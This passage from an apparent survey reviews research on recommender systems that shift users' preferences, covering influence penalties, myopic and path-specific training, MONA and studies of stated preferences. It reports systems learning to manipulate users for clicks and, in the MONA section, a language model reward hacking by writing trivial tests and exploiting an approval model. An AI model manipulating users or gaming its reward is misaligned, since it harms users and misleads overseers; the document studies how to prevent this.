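| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have had under inaction | Those that serve these preferences | Gives up on improving people's preferences beyond their natural course; makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, which must follow their natural course | None beyond those that would happen anyway | Rules out beneficial influence; often leaves only inaction |
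| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Those that pay off immediately | Rewards clickbait; makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Those that serve this set | Depends on the designers' judgment; can still change the user |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | Those that no possible version of the user rates worse than inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

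The 2022 penalty in effect combines the real-time, initial and natural-shifts objectives. With equal weights and inaction as the natural course, always showing Bob conspiracy theories over ten steps scores −1,200 (800 − 1,000 − 1,000), while never showing them scores 300, so the system would not show them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, always showing them scores 1,200 and never showing them scores −1,020. The system would then keep him a conspiracy theorist, although he would lose interest at once if it left him alone. This is a serious weakness on a real platform, where many users have spent years with an earlier algorithm.

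### Why the numbers are not enough

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, and scores a nudge at −100. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energized and wants it to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge, although respecting Diana's wish to be left alone is also defensible. Anyone who wants the system to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob needs information that the scores don't contain.

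Designers could try to add the missing information, such as whether a change depends on false beliefs, as Bob's probably does and Diana's doesn't. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from users, which seems right for a feed that covers every subject from politics to cookery. Mistakes are therefore likely, but the information that designers can add may still prevent some of the worst ones.

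ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is meant to avoid judging which influence is legitimate. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the user could reach. The designers then choose a qualifying policy for which any alternative that is better under one set of preferences is worse under another.

For Bob, Derek and Diana, this rule selects inaction. Original Bob's best outcome is never to see a conspiracy theory, so any exposure fails the test, and tired Diana's preferences rule out the nudge in the same way. The rule gives a veto to every version of the user that could exist, including those that only manipulation could produce, so a system with more ways of changing someone may face more vetoes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if it permits nothing useful, developers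 may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. The rule is also difficult to apply to a feed, which has to show something.

### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, accept the initial preferences as a baseline and design a recommender that stays close to them. Items and preferences are vectors, as in the 2022 simulation, and preferences change by an explicit rule:

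p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + ηₜ (pₜᵀqₜ) qₜ

Here pₜ is the user's preferences, qₜ is the recommended item and ηₜ sets how strongly the item affects the user. Rescaling p̃ₜ₊₁ to length 1 gives the new preferences. An item the user likes draws their preferences towards it, and one they dislike pushes their preferences away.

In this model, a recommender can get high ratings without learning much about the user. It can pick any item the user likes even slightly and keep showing it, and the user will come to love it. The recommender's regret, its total shortfall from a perfect score, never exceeds a fixed amount, however long it runs. If it keeps showing each user the item closest to their tastes, people with somewhat different tastes end up with the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.

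To reward stable preferences instead, they score each step by pₜᵀp₀, the similarity between the user's current and initial preferences. Always showing the closest item does badly by this measure. Suppose a user's preferences point to 0° and the only items are at 20° and −30°. Always showing the item at 20° makes the user's preferences drift there, after which every step scores about 0.06 below the maximum of 1 (cos 20° ≈ 0.94). Regret, the total shortfall, therefore grows in proportion to time.

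The proposed solution is to choose items at random, with probabilities that make their pulls on the user's preferences cancel out. In this example, the system would show the item at 20° about 57% of the time and the one at −30° about 43%. In general, p₀ has to be the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ, which is the direction that repeated recommendations reinforce most. The user's average liking for the items would be about 0.91. If the system showed only the closest item, it would start at 0.94 and rise towards 1, so keeping this user's preferences stable reduces their enjoyment relatively little.

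Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with high probability, regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. The proof has several conditions:

- The system knows the user's initial preferences exactly.
- The available items are varied enough to balance around those preferences.
- The items in the rotation are similar enough that liking one never means disliking another.
- Each new item affects the user less than the one before.

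The first condition is the hardest to meet, because every recommendation the system makes to learn someone's preferences also changes them. Dean and Morgenstern show that ratings can in principle reveal the initial preferences, but they leave designing a method that handles noisy ratings to later work.

The proof also requires each recommendation to have a very small effect from the start. How small depends on a constant, and Dean and Morgenstern say only that it is less than 175. If it is close to 175, the user in the two-item example would move by less than a hundredth of a degree over 1,000 recommendations, whatever the system showed. Dean and Morgenstern say the conditions could be relaxed somewhat, but the current guarantee is more informative about the very long run than about a few months of use. A platform could still try balancing one pull against another, since that idea doesn't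 depend on the proof.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let a system change preferences within limits. They define Δ(t) as the distance at time t between the user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and propose two constraints:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is meant as a budget for total influence and δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formulas don't quite work that way. Because Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline rather than the change since the previous step, δ limits how far the user can be from the baseline but lets the system cover that distance in a single step. Limiting the difference between Δ(t+1) and Δ(t) would be closer to a speed limit. A change also keeps using up the budget for as long as it lasts. A listener whose taste settles 0.2 away from the baseline would use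 up a budget of 5 in 25 steps, even if nothing changed after the first. Finally, Δ compares averages, so it could be zero for a system that is equally likely to push a user to the left or to the right.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. In such cases, limiting the system's influence would also limit its ability to help.

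Under their test, a user endorses what happened if, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of the period, they would not have wanted things to go differently. Bob's conversion would pass, so the test has the same weakness as the final-reward objective. They mention requiring endorsement over a longer window as an alternative, but a thorough conversion would pass that too if the window opened after it. A later section covers the separate problem of how to find out what people endorse.

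Another of their constraints protects Bob better by forbidding the system to make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. That would rule out converting him, assuming the conspiracy theories are false, while allowing the trainer to nudge Diana. It restricts changes of taste less, because they need not involve any mistake about the facts. Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They have yet to choose the thresholds and measures, and they report no tests.

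### The case against holding preferences still

People's preferences change a great deal even without recommender systems. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to novelty and social approval, while older people put more weight on emotional stability and close relationships. Education also changes preferences, often deliberately. A system that prevented such changes would harm people, even if it faithfully satisfied their original wishes.

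Some changes are also hard to judge in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they change what people value and that people cannot know beforehand what they will be like. Becoming a parent is a common example. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on Paul's work in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* to argue that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from such experiences. They also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. But a recommender partly shapes those future values through what it shows, so giving them weight could reward it for creating values that are easy to satisfy.

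Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of how anchoring might affect a whole population. Each simulated person has a personal AI assistant with its own estimate of that person's values. The simplest version, with one person and one assistant, has two equations:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the set of values that currently works best in society. The person learns from society at rate w, while the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate with strength α. The assistant updates that estimate at rate λ, so it is always based partly on the past. If E moves at a steady speed v, the person eventually trails behind it by a constant distance:

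(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

By default, α and λ are both 0.1, and the person trails twice as far behind as they would without the assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 makes that six times as far. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger pull always lowers utility in this version when drift is steady. In simulations of 1,000 people with social ties, stronger anchoring also lowered the population's utility and slowed its recovery from sudden changes in society.

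This result follows fairly directly from the assumptions. Utility in the model measures how closely people's values fit the current environment, and the anchor holds them back from adapting to it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society can move in a harmful direction, for instance if it erodes protections for human rights, and that anchoring might then protect people. They propose that the assistant weaken its pull when someone's values are far from those that suit the environment. To do that, the assistant would need to know which values are suitable, and people disagree about this.

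The formula is more informative about out-of-date baselines. If the assistant updates its estimate quickly, λ is large and most of the extra lag disappears. A recommender could likewise update the baseline preferences against which it measures its influence. But frequent updates would let it change people's preferences a lot in small steps, since each new baseline would include all its influence so far. Infrequent updates would penalize it for changes users had made for good reasons of their own.

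### Judging how the change came about

A different approach is to ask how a preference changed instead of how far it moved or where it ended up. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann argues in the first essay, *Premise one*, that human values are malleable, so a system cannot treat them as fixed.

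Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychoactive substances and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, a test based only on the outcome cannot distinguish the two cases. Ammann provisionally suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they are to slow, stop or redirect it.

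Ammann describes a harder case in which a recommender starts showing jazz videos to Finley, who has no particular opinion of jazz. Within a few weeks, Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books on the subject. Unlike Daniel, Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the company's commercial interests influenced what the feed showed. The feed may also have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nothing in the story resembles the cult's coercion. Ammann concludes that the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

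The other proposals give more definite answers, but they conflict. Dean and Morgenstern's recommender would have balanced the jazz videos with other things to keep Finley indifferent. An influence budget might forbid the change in Finley's taste because it was large. The change would pass Kanwal and Tran's tests of endorsement and accuracy, since Finley presumably endorses it by now and it doesn't seem to involve false beliefs. ParetoUD would have blocked it if any possible version of Finley regretted the hours spent on jazz.

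Ammann's criterion has the practical advantage of pointing to facts that a platform could check without estimating anyone's preferences, such as whether Finley could see less jazz by pressing "not interested" and whether other music remained easy to find. If the button had no effect, or if the feed brought the jazz videos back whenever Finley lost interest, the change would look much less legitimate, even if Finley were just as happy with the result.

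Working controls are not enough, because the feed may change whether people want to use them. Someone who has become a jazz fan has no reason to press "not interested". Finley's going to concerts unprompted doesn't prove much either, since Elsa might do the same. The most useful time to ask Finley is therefore early on, after a few of the videos, when Finley is not yet a fan and could easily do without them. A platform could point out that the feed is about to show much more jazz and ask whether that is welcome.

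## Can a system be trained so that it gains nothing by changing preferences?

Penalties and influence budgets leave the system's incentive to influence users in place and are meant to outweigh it, so someone has to decide how much change is too much. Other proposals alter training so that the system isn't rewarded for changing what users want, though it may still do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing the reward is often better than rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

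### Myopic training

The simplest proposal is to make the system myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate reward, because the reward for changing someone's tastes usually comes later. Krueger and colleagues show that this is harder than it sounds. They study auto-induced distributional shift, their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score this way by changing what people like or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

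An incentive is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Myopia hides the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, since a more predictable audience would still raise the system's score. A change elsewhere in the training process can therefore lead the system to start acting on it.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5, but a myopic system should defect every time, and ordinary myopic learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although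 each still learned only from its immediate reward. The selection step compared learners by their reward at the end of an interval, when habitual cooperators were already benefiting from their earlier choices.

A company that runs several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the highest engagement selects in much the same way. None of the recommenders plans ahead, but if one happens to make its users easier to please, the company will probably keep it.

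Myopia can fail even without selection. In a version of the game with specially chosen starting conditions, 10 of 30 myopic Q-learning systems learned to cooperate most of the time. They usually repeated their previous action, so they wrongly credited the current action with the reward that the previous one had produced.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would choose. Seeing an article always increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers built both effects into the simulation, so the experiment tested only whether the training method would amplify them. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further.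 The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically dominated the audience. Among systems of equal accuracy, population-based training increased these shifts only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable systems exploit the incentive.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from a learner's actions goes to another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on the shifts caused by population-based training. The copies began with identical users but diverged, so learners kept encountering users whom other learners had changed. A platform that rotated recommenders among groups of real users would have the same problem.

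### Clickbait and the planning horizon

Even a perfectly myopic recommender has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its immediate reward. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but makes users distrust the feed.

Suppose a trusting user clicks on ordinary news with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.6. After seeing one piece of clickbait, the user loses trust and clicks on anything with probability only 0.3. A myopic system, which maximizes only the next click, shows clickbait immediately and averages 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 clicks over ten recommendations. A system that plans over all ten shows news nine times and then clickbait, when the loss of trust can no longer reduce later clicks, and averages 9 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 5.1. If the session has no fixed end and the system always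 plans at least two steps ahead, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait, apparently with success.

A longer horizon is also risky because it lets a system learn kinds of influence that take many steps and leaves more time for the benefits to exceed the initial loss, as with Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of settings in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and can never return to the first. They prove that if the changed user would yield a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, changing the user becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

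There may be no safe intermediate planning horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct one example in which the system gains from influencing users only when it plans 6 to 15 steps ahead. In another, it gains only when the number of steps is odd. These examples are contrived, but a real platform can influence people in many ways that take different amounts of time to work. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to gain from encouraging compulsive use. Researchers don't yet know whether live recommenders have learned such slower, harmful strategies.

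### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

Designers can also restrict which consequences earn reward, instead of how far ahead the system looks. Kasirzadeh and Evans defined user tampering with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from recommendations through users' interests to clicks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues proved in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive.

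It is hard to stop a recommender from influencing preferences, because anything people watch may affect them. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that the reward stays the same if those opinions change. The predictions must not include the effects of changed opinions, which ordinary click records may well contain. One of their suggestions is to train the prediction model by showing each user only a single post, but a platform that did this could not use most of its data.

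Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea to systems that act repeatedly. They call part of a situation delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective credits an action with all its effects on reward except those that pass through the delicate part:

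V(a) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, z̄ₜ)]

Here z̄ₜ represents the preferences the user would have had at step t if the system had taken a default action, and sₜ is everything else about the situation, which action a can affect. The reward r therefore depends on what the system does, but not on how its actions change the user's preferences.

The earlier example of cookery and conspiracy videos shows the difference. The click probabilities again start at 0.4 for cookery and 0.2 for conspiracy, but now a single conspiracy video is enough to raise the conspiracy probability to 0.7. The default action is to show cookery. The expected clicks over two recommendations are as follows.

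| Videos shown | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery, then cookery | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Cookery, then conspiracy | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Conspiracy, then cookery | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Conspiracy, then conspiracy | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

The ordinary objective favours two conspiracy videos. The path-specific objective scores the second video as if the first had not changed the user's tastes, so it favours cookery.

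If a friend then gets the user interested in conspiracy theories, the system will start recommending them, because it bases each decision on the user's current preferences and doesn't try to restore the old ones. This avoids much of the lock-in caused by scoring everything by a user's initial preferences, but the system will also cater to a taste however the user acquired it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which earns nothing, and then takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. When the path-specific agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in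 by accident and then deliberately took the short path. A recommender that occasionally tries random items could gain from a taste it had created by accident.

Designers can estimate z̄ₜ by simulating a policy they trust, by writing a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by holding preferences fixed. These options resemble the baselines for penalties, but the choice matters less here because any baseline that the system's actions can't affect will remove the incentive to change preferences. A poor choice makes the system worse at predicting clicks but doesn't reward it for moving users towards the baseline.

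### Influence as a side effect

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, using the path-specific objective to decide which recommenders to copy. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with attracting people through good service. All three ways of estimating z̄ₜ slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though simulating a random recommender worked slightly better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

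None of these methods stopped the drift. Users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender that accurately picks their favourite topic strengthens that interest every time. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change preferences makes a system safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system without that incentive is unlikely to do harm through the influence it still has. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions.

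Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political attitudes on X that may have happened without any incentive for the system to cause it, which gives some reason to doubt that preferences are stable. One experiment can't settle how stable preferences are in general. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, although a single harmful side effect is enough to disprove it.

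Side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 objection by Armstrong and Gorman, describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. A recommender that isn't rewarded for radicalizing this user will still show such content repeatedly, because it attracts clicks even if the user's views never change. The effect on the user may be the same as if the system had been rewarded for radicalizing them. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever all the best ways of pursuing it change people's preferences, even as a side effect, compared with what they would be if the system did nothing.

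A similar problem arises if designers protect a variable but not its proxies. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little if another can stand in for it. For example, a platform might treat a user's political opinions as delicate, but not the list of accounts the user follows. The system could then gain by changing whom people follow, which would affect their opinions.

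A platform would also struggle to calculate the objective. Suppose a good first recommendation makes someone visit more often. The extra visits produce more clicks, which should count, but they also expose the user to more content, which may change their tastes in ways that should not count. No experiment can give people the extra visits while leaving their tastes as they would have been without them, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A simulator can calculate them, but it needs a model of how users' preferences change, so the method still faces the difficulties of estimating preferences from clicks.

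*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* distinguishes removing an incentive, for instance by restricting what a system can affect, from hiding it by training the system as if its outputs had no influence on users. Path-specific objectives hide the incentive by this definition, and changed preferences would still bring the company more clicks. If the company trained several recommenders this way and kept the one with the highest actual engagement, that selection could undo the benefit of the training.

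### Replacing foresight with approval

Since 2024, researchers have applied myopic training to large language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), which aims to keep the safety benefits of myopic training without giving up foresight. Each action's reward combines the immediate result with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The system can therefore learn to take preparatory steps, but only those whose value the overseer recognizes in advance. In the corresponding causal diagram, the system has an incentive to control its current reward, including the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward.

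In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve programming problems in two steps. The model earned a reward first for writing correct test cases and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that even bad code could pass. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the code influence how the model learned to write tests. The resulting code scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on independent ones. Preference manipulation has a similar structure, since an early action lowers the standard that later actions must meet.

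MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. In another task, the researchers based approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model completed the job, and the trained model soon learned to exploit this copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a third experiment, set in a simple grid world, and examines what happens when the system learns its approval signal. As approval depends more on outcomes, the method may turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

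For a recommender, this would mean having someone judge whether a recommendation is likely to serve the user well, without looking at the user's later engagement. Rewards for later engagement, such as those Pinterest has deployed, would not qualify. No published trial appears to have tested either MONA or path-specific objectives on a live recommender.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They expect MONA to reduce performance in some cases, because a system can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merits. MONA also doesn't prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. Clickbait is a similar problem, so the overseer would have to recognize it and disapprove. A large platform makes far too many recommendations for people to judge each one,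 so the approval would probably have to come from a model trained on a sample of human judgments. Training would then reward the recommender for exploiting that model's mistakes.

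## Does it help to rank by what people say they want?

A platform could ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers instead of by engagement. This would limit manipulation only if a feed changes what people say they want less easily than it changes what they click on. Enough people would also have to answer.

### When longer visits mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a platform that wants only to please its users can fail if it relies on their behaviour. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

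Their model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", whose preferences they treat as the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 moves on to the next with probability p, whether or not system 2 wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. When system 1 isn't interested, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead. This gives

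welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the term with q covers the items the user wanted, and the term with p covers the items viewed after the user had seen enough. If welfare would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away altogether. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, four feeds would compare as follows.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
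| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of items viewed cannot tell the moreish feed from the one that stays interesting for longer. If it keeps making the original feed more moreish, visits lengthen to 15 items, where the user's welfare is zero. If it makes the feed any more moreish than that, the user abruptly quits. Visits to the very moreish feed would last 19 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the user never opens it.

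Moreishness isn't always harmful. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.4p, welfare increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. So a platform can't solve the problem by removing everything that appeals to impulse.

Preferences don't change in this model, so it describes a recommender misreading preferences rather than manipulating them. But a recommender that benefits from users' impulses also benefits from strengthening them. Basing its reward on system 2's judgment would remove that incentive, though it is difficult to find out what that judgment is.

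### Looking for better clues in behaviour

Some kinds of behaviour may reflect considered preferences better than others. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people use only system 2 to decide whether to visit the platform. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) therefore use the probability that a user will return as a sign of long-term satisfaction. They report that this works better than optimizing engagement, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

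Real people may return out of habit. Even without habit, a user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model returns whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so a return visit reveals little about the size of the benefit. Rewarding return visits also requires the system to account for effects that arrive days or weeks later, which gives it time to increase its reward by changing the user.

Likes and reposts may be better evidence than replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts from their feeds, which were collected in 2024. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those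 posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

People's likes and reposts aligned fairly well with their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. X's formula, which weights replies far more heavily than likes, would strengthen this effect. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the individual engagement data cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

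Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. In their model, each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value t, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest λu + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. Anwar and colleagues assume people give enrichment more weight when rating an item afterwards than when choosing it, so differences between ratings and choices help separate the two values.

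Their model also includes what the user might do instead of using the platform. The following invented values, with λ = 0.4, show why this matters.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the platform | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Thriller on the platform | 6 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Gossip on another site | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |

The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. If the alternative is gossip, which has an enrichment value of 2, a platform that recommends only the documentary loses the user to gossip, while recommending the thriller would give the user 6. If the alternative is studying, which has a value of 10, the thriller would draw the user away from it, so the platform should recommend either the documentary, which the user will ignore, or nothing.

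Anwar and colleagues found that their method beat alternatives that did not account for temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Most companies would have little reason to adopt the part of the method that sends users away.

### Testing ideal and stated preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested whether a recommender could give people what they wish they wanted. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one model to predict each person's actual preferences and another to predict their ideal ones, using that person's reactions to other articles.

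In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then received one recommendation, chosen by one of the two models or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the models recommended different articles. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one, but the researchers eventually had everyone read the recommended article. Every row below except the first shows average scores on a seven-point scale.

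| Outcome | Actual-preference model | Ideal-preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay 19% more per month for the service when it followed their ideal preferences. This is encouraging for companies, but the payment was hypothetical and the difference in willingness to use the service again was small. A real platform would also have to keep users even though they would enjoy what they read somewhat less.

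The finding that people felt better off results partly from the experiment's design. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably say both that they would ideally read such an article and, afterward, that it did them good. Neither answer shows that the article helped. The experiment does show that the two questions elicit different preferences and that a model can predict both well enough to change what people receive.

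Showing people the content they ask for on a social network may have side effects. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They showed users these posts in random order and asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

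Users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological selection's. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

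Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each user. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty posts. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement-based one. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer posts from the other political side. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many on the other side. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how users felt about either side.

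People who ask for a calmer feed may therefore get one that agrees with them more. Milli and colleagues partly remedied this by breaking ties between equally scored posts in favour of those less hostile towards political opponents, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Posts often tie on a three-point scale, so the rule could affect many of them.

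The experiment re-ranked posts that people had already judged, and nobody used the third feed for even a day. The pool of posts was also small, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of it. Some users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), found less sign of political narrowing. Young American adults had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each type they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources but were no more likely to engage with those posts.

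Kim and colleagues then asked 20 participants to build a news feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative. These feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and contained about as wide a mix of political views as a feed ranked by engagement. But the researchers had deliberately stocked the selection with a range of views, and people choosing for someone else may be more public-spirited than when choosing for themselves. Kim and colleagues also excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the study can't show how common the gap between the two is.

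### Requests in ordinary language

Rating posts one at a time is tedious, and a rating doesn't explain what the user liked or disliked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type a request instead, such as to see respectful posts from people who disagree with them. The request adds a term to the usual weighted sum:

score(u,i,r) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u,i) + w꜀ v(u,i,r)

Here v(u,i,r) estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given request r, and w꜀ is the weight of the request. The original sum remains because nobody can write down everything they like.

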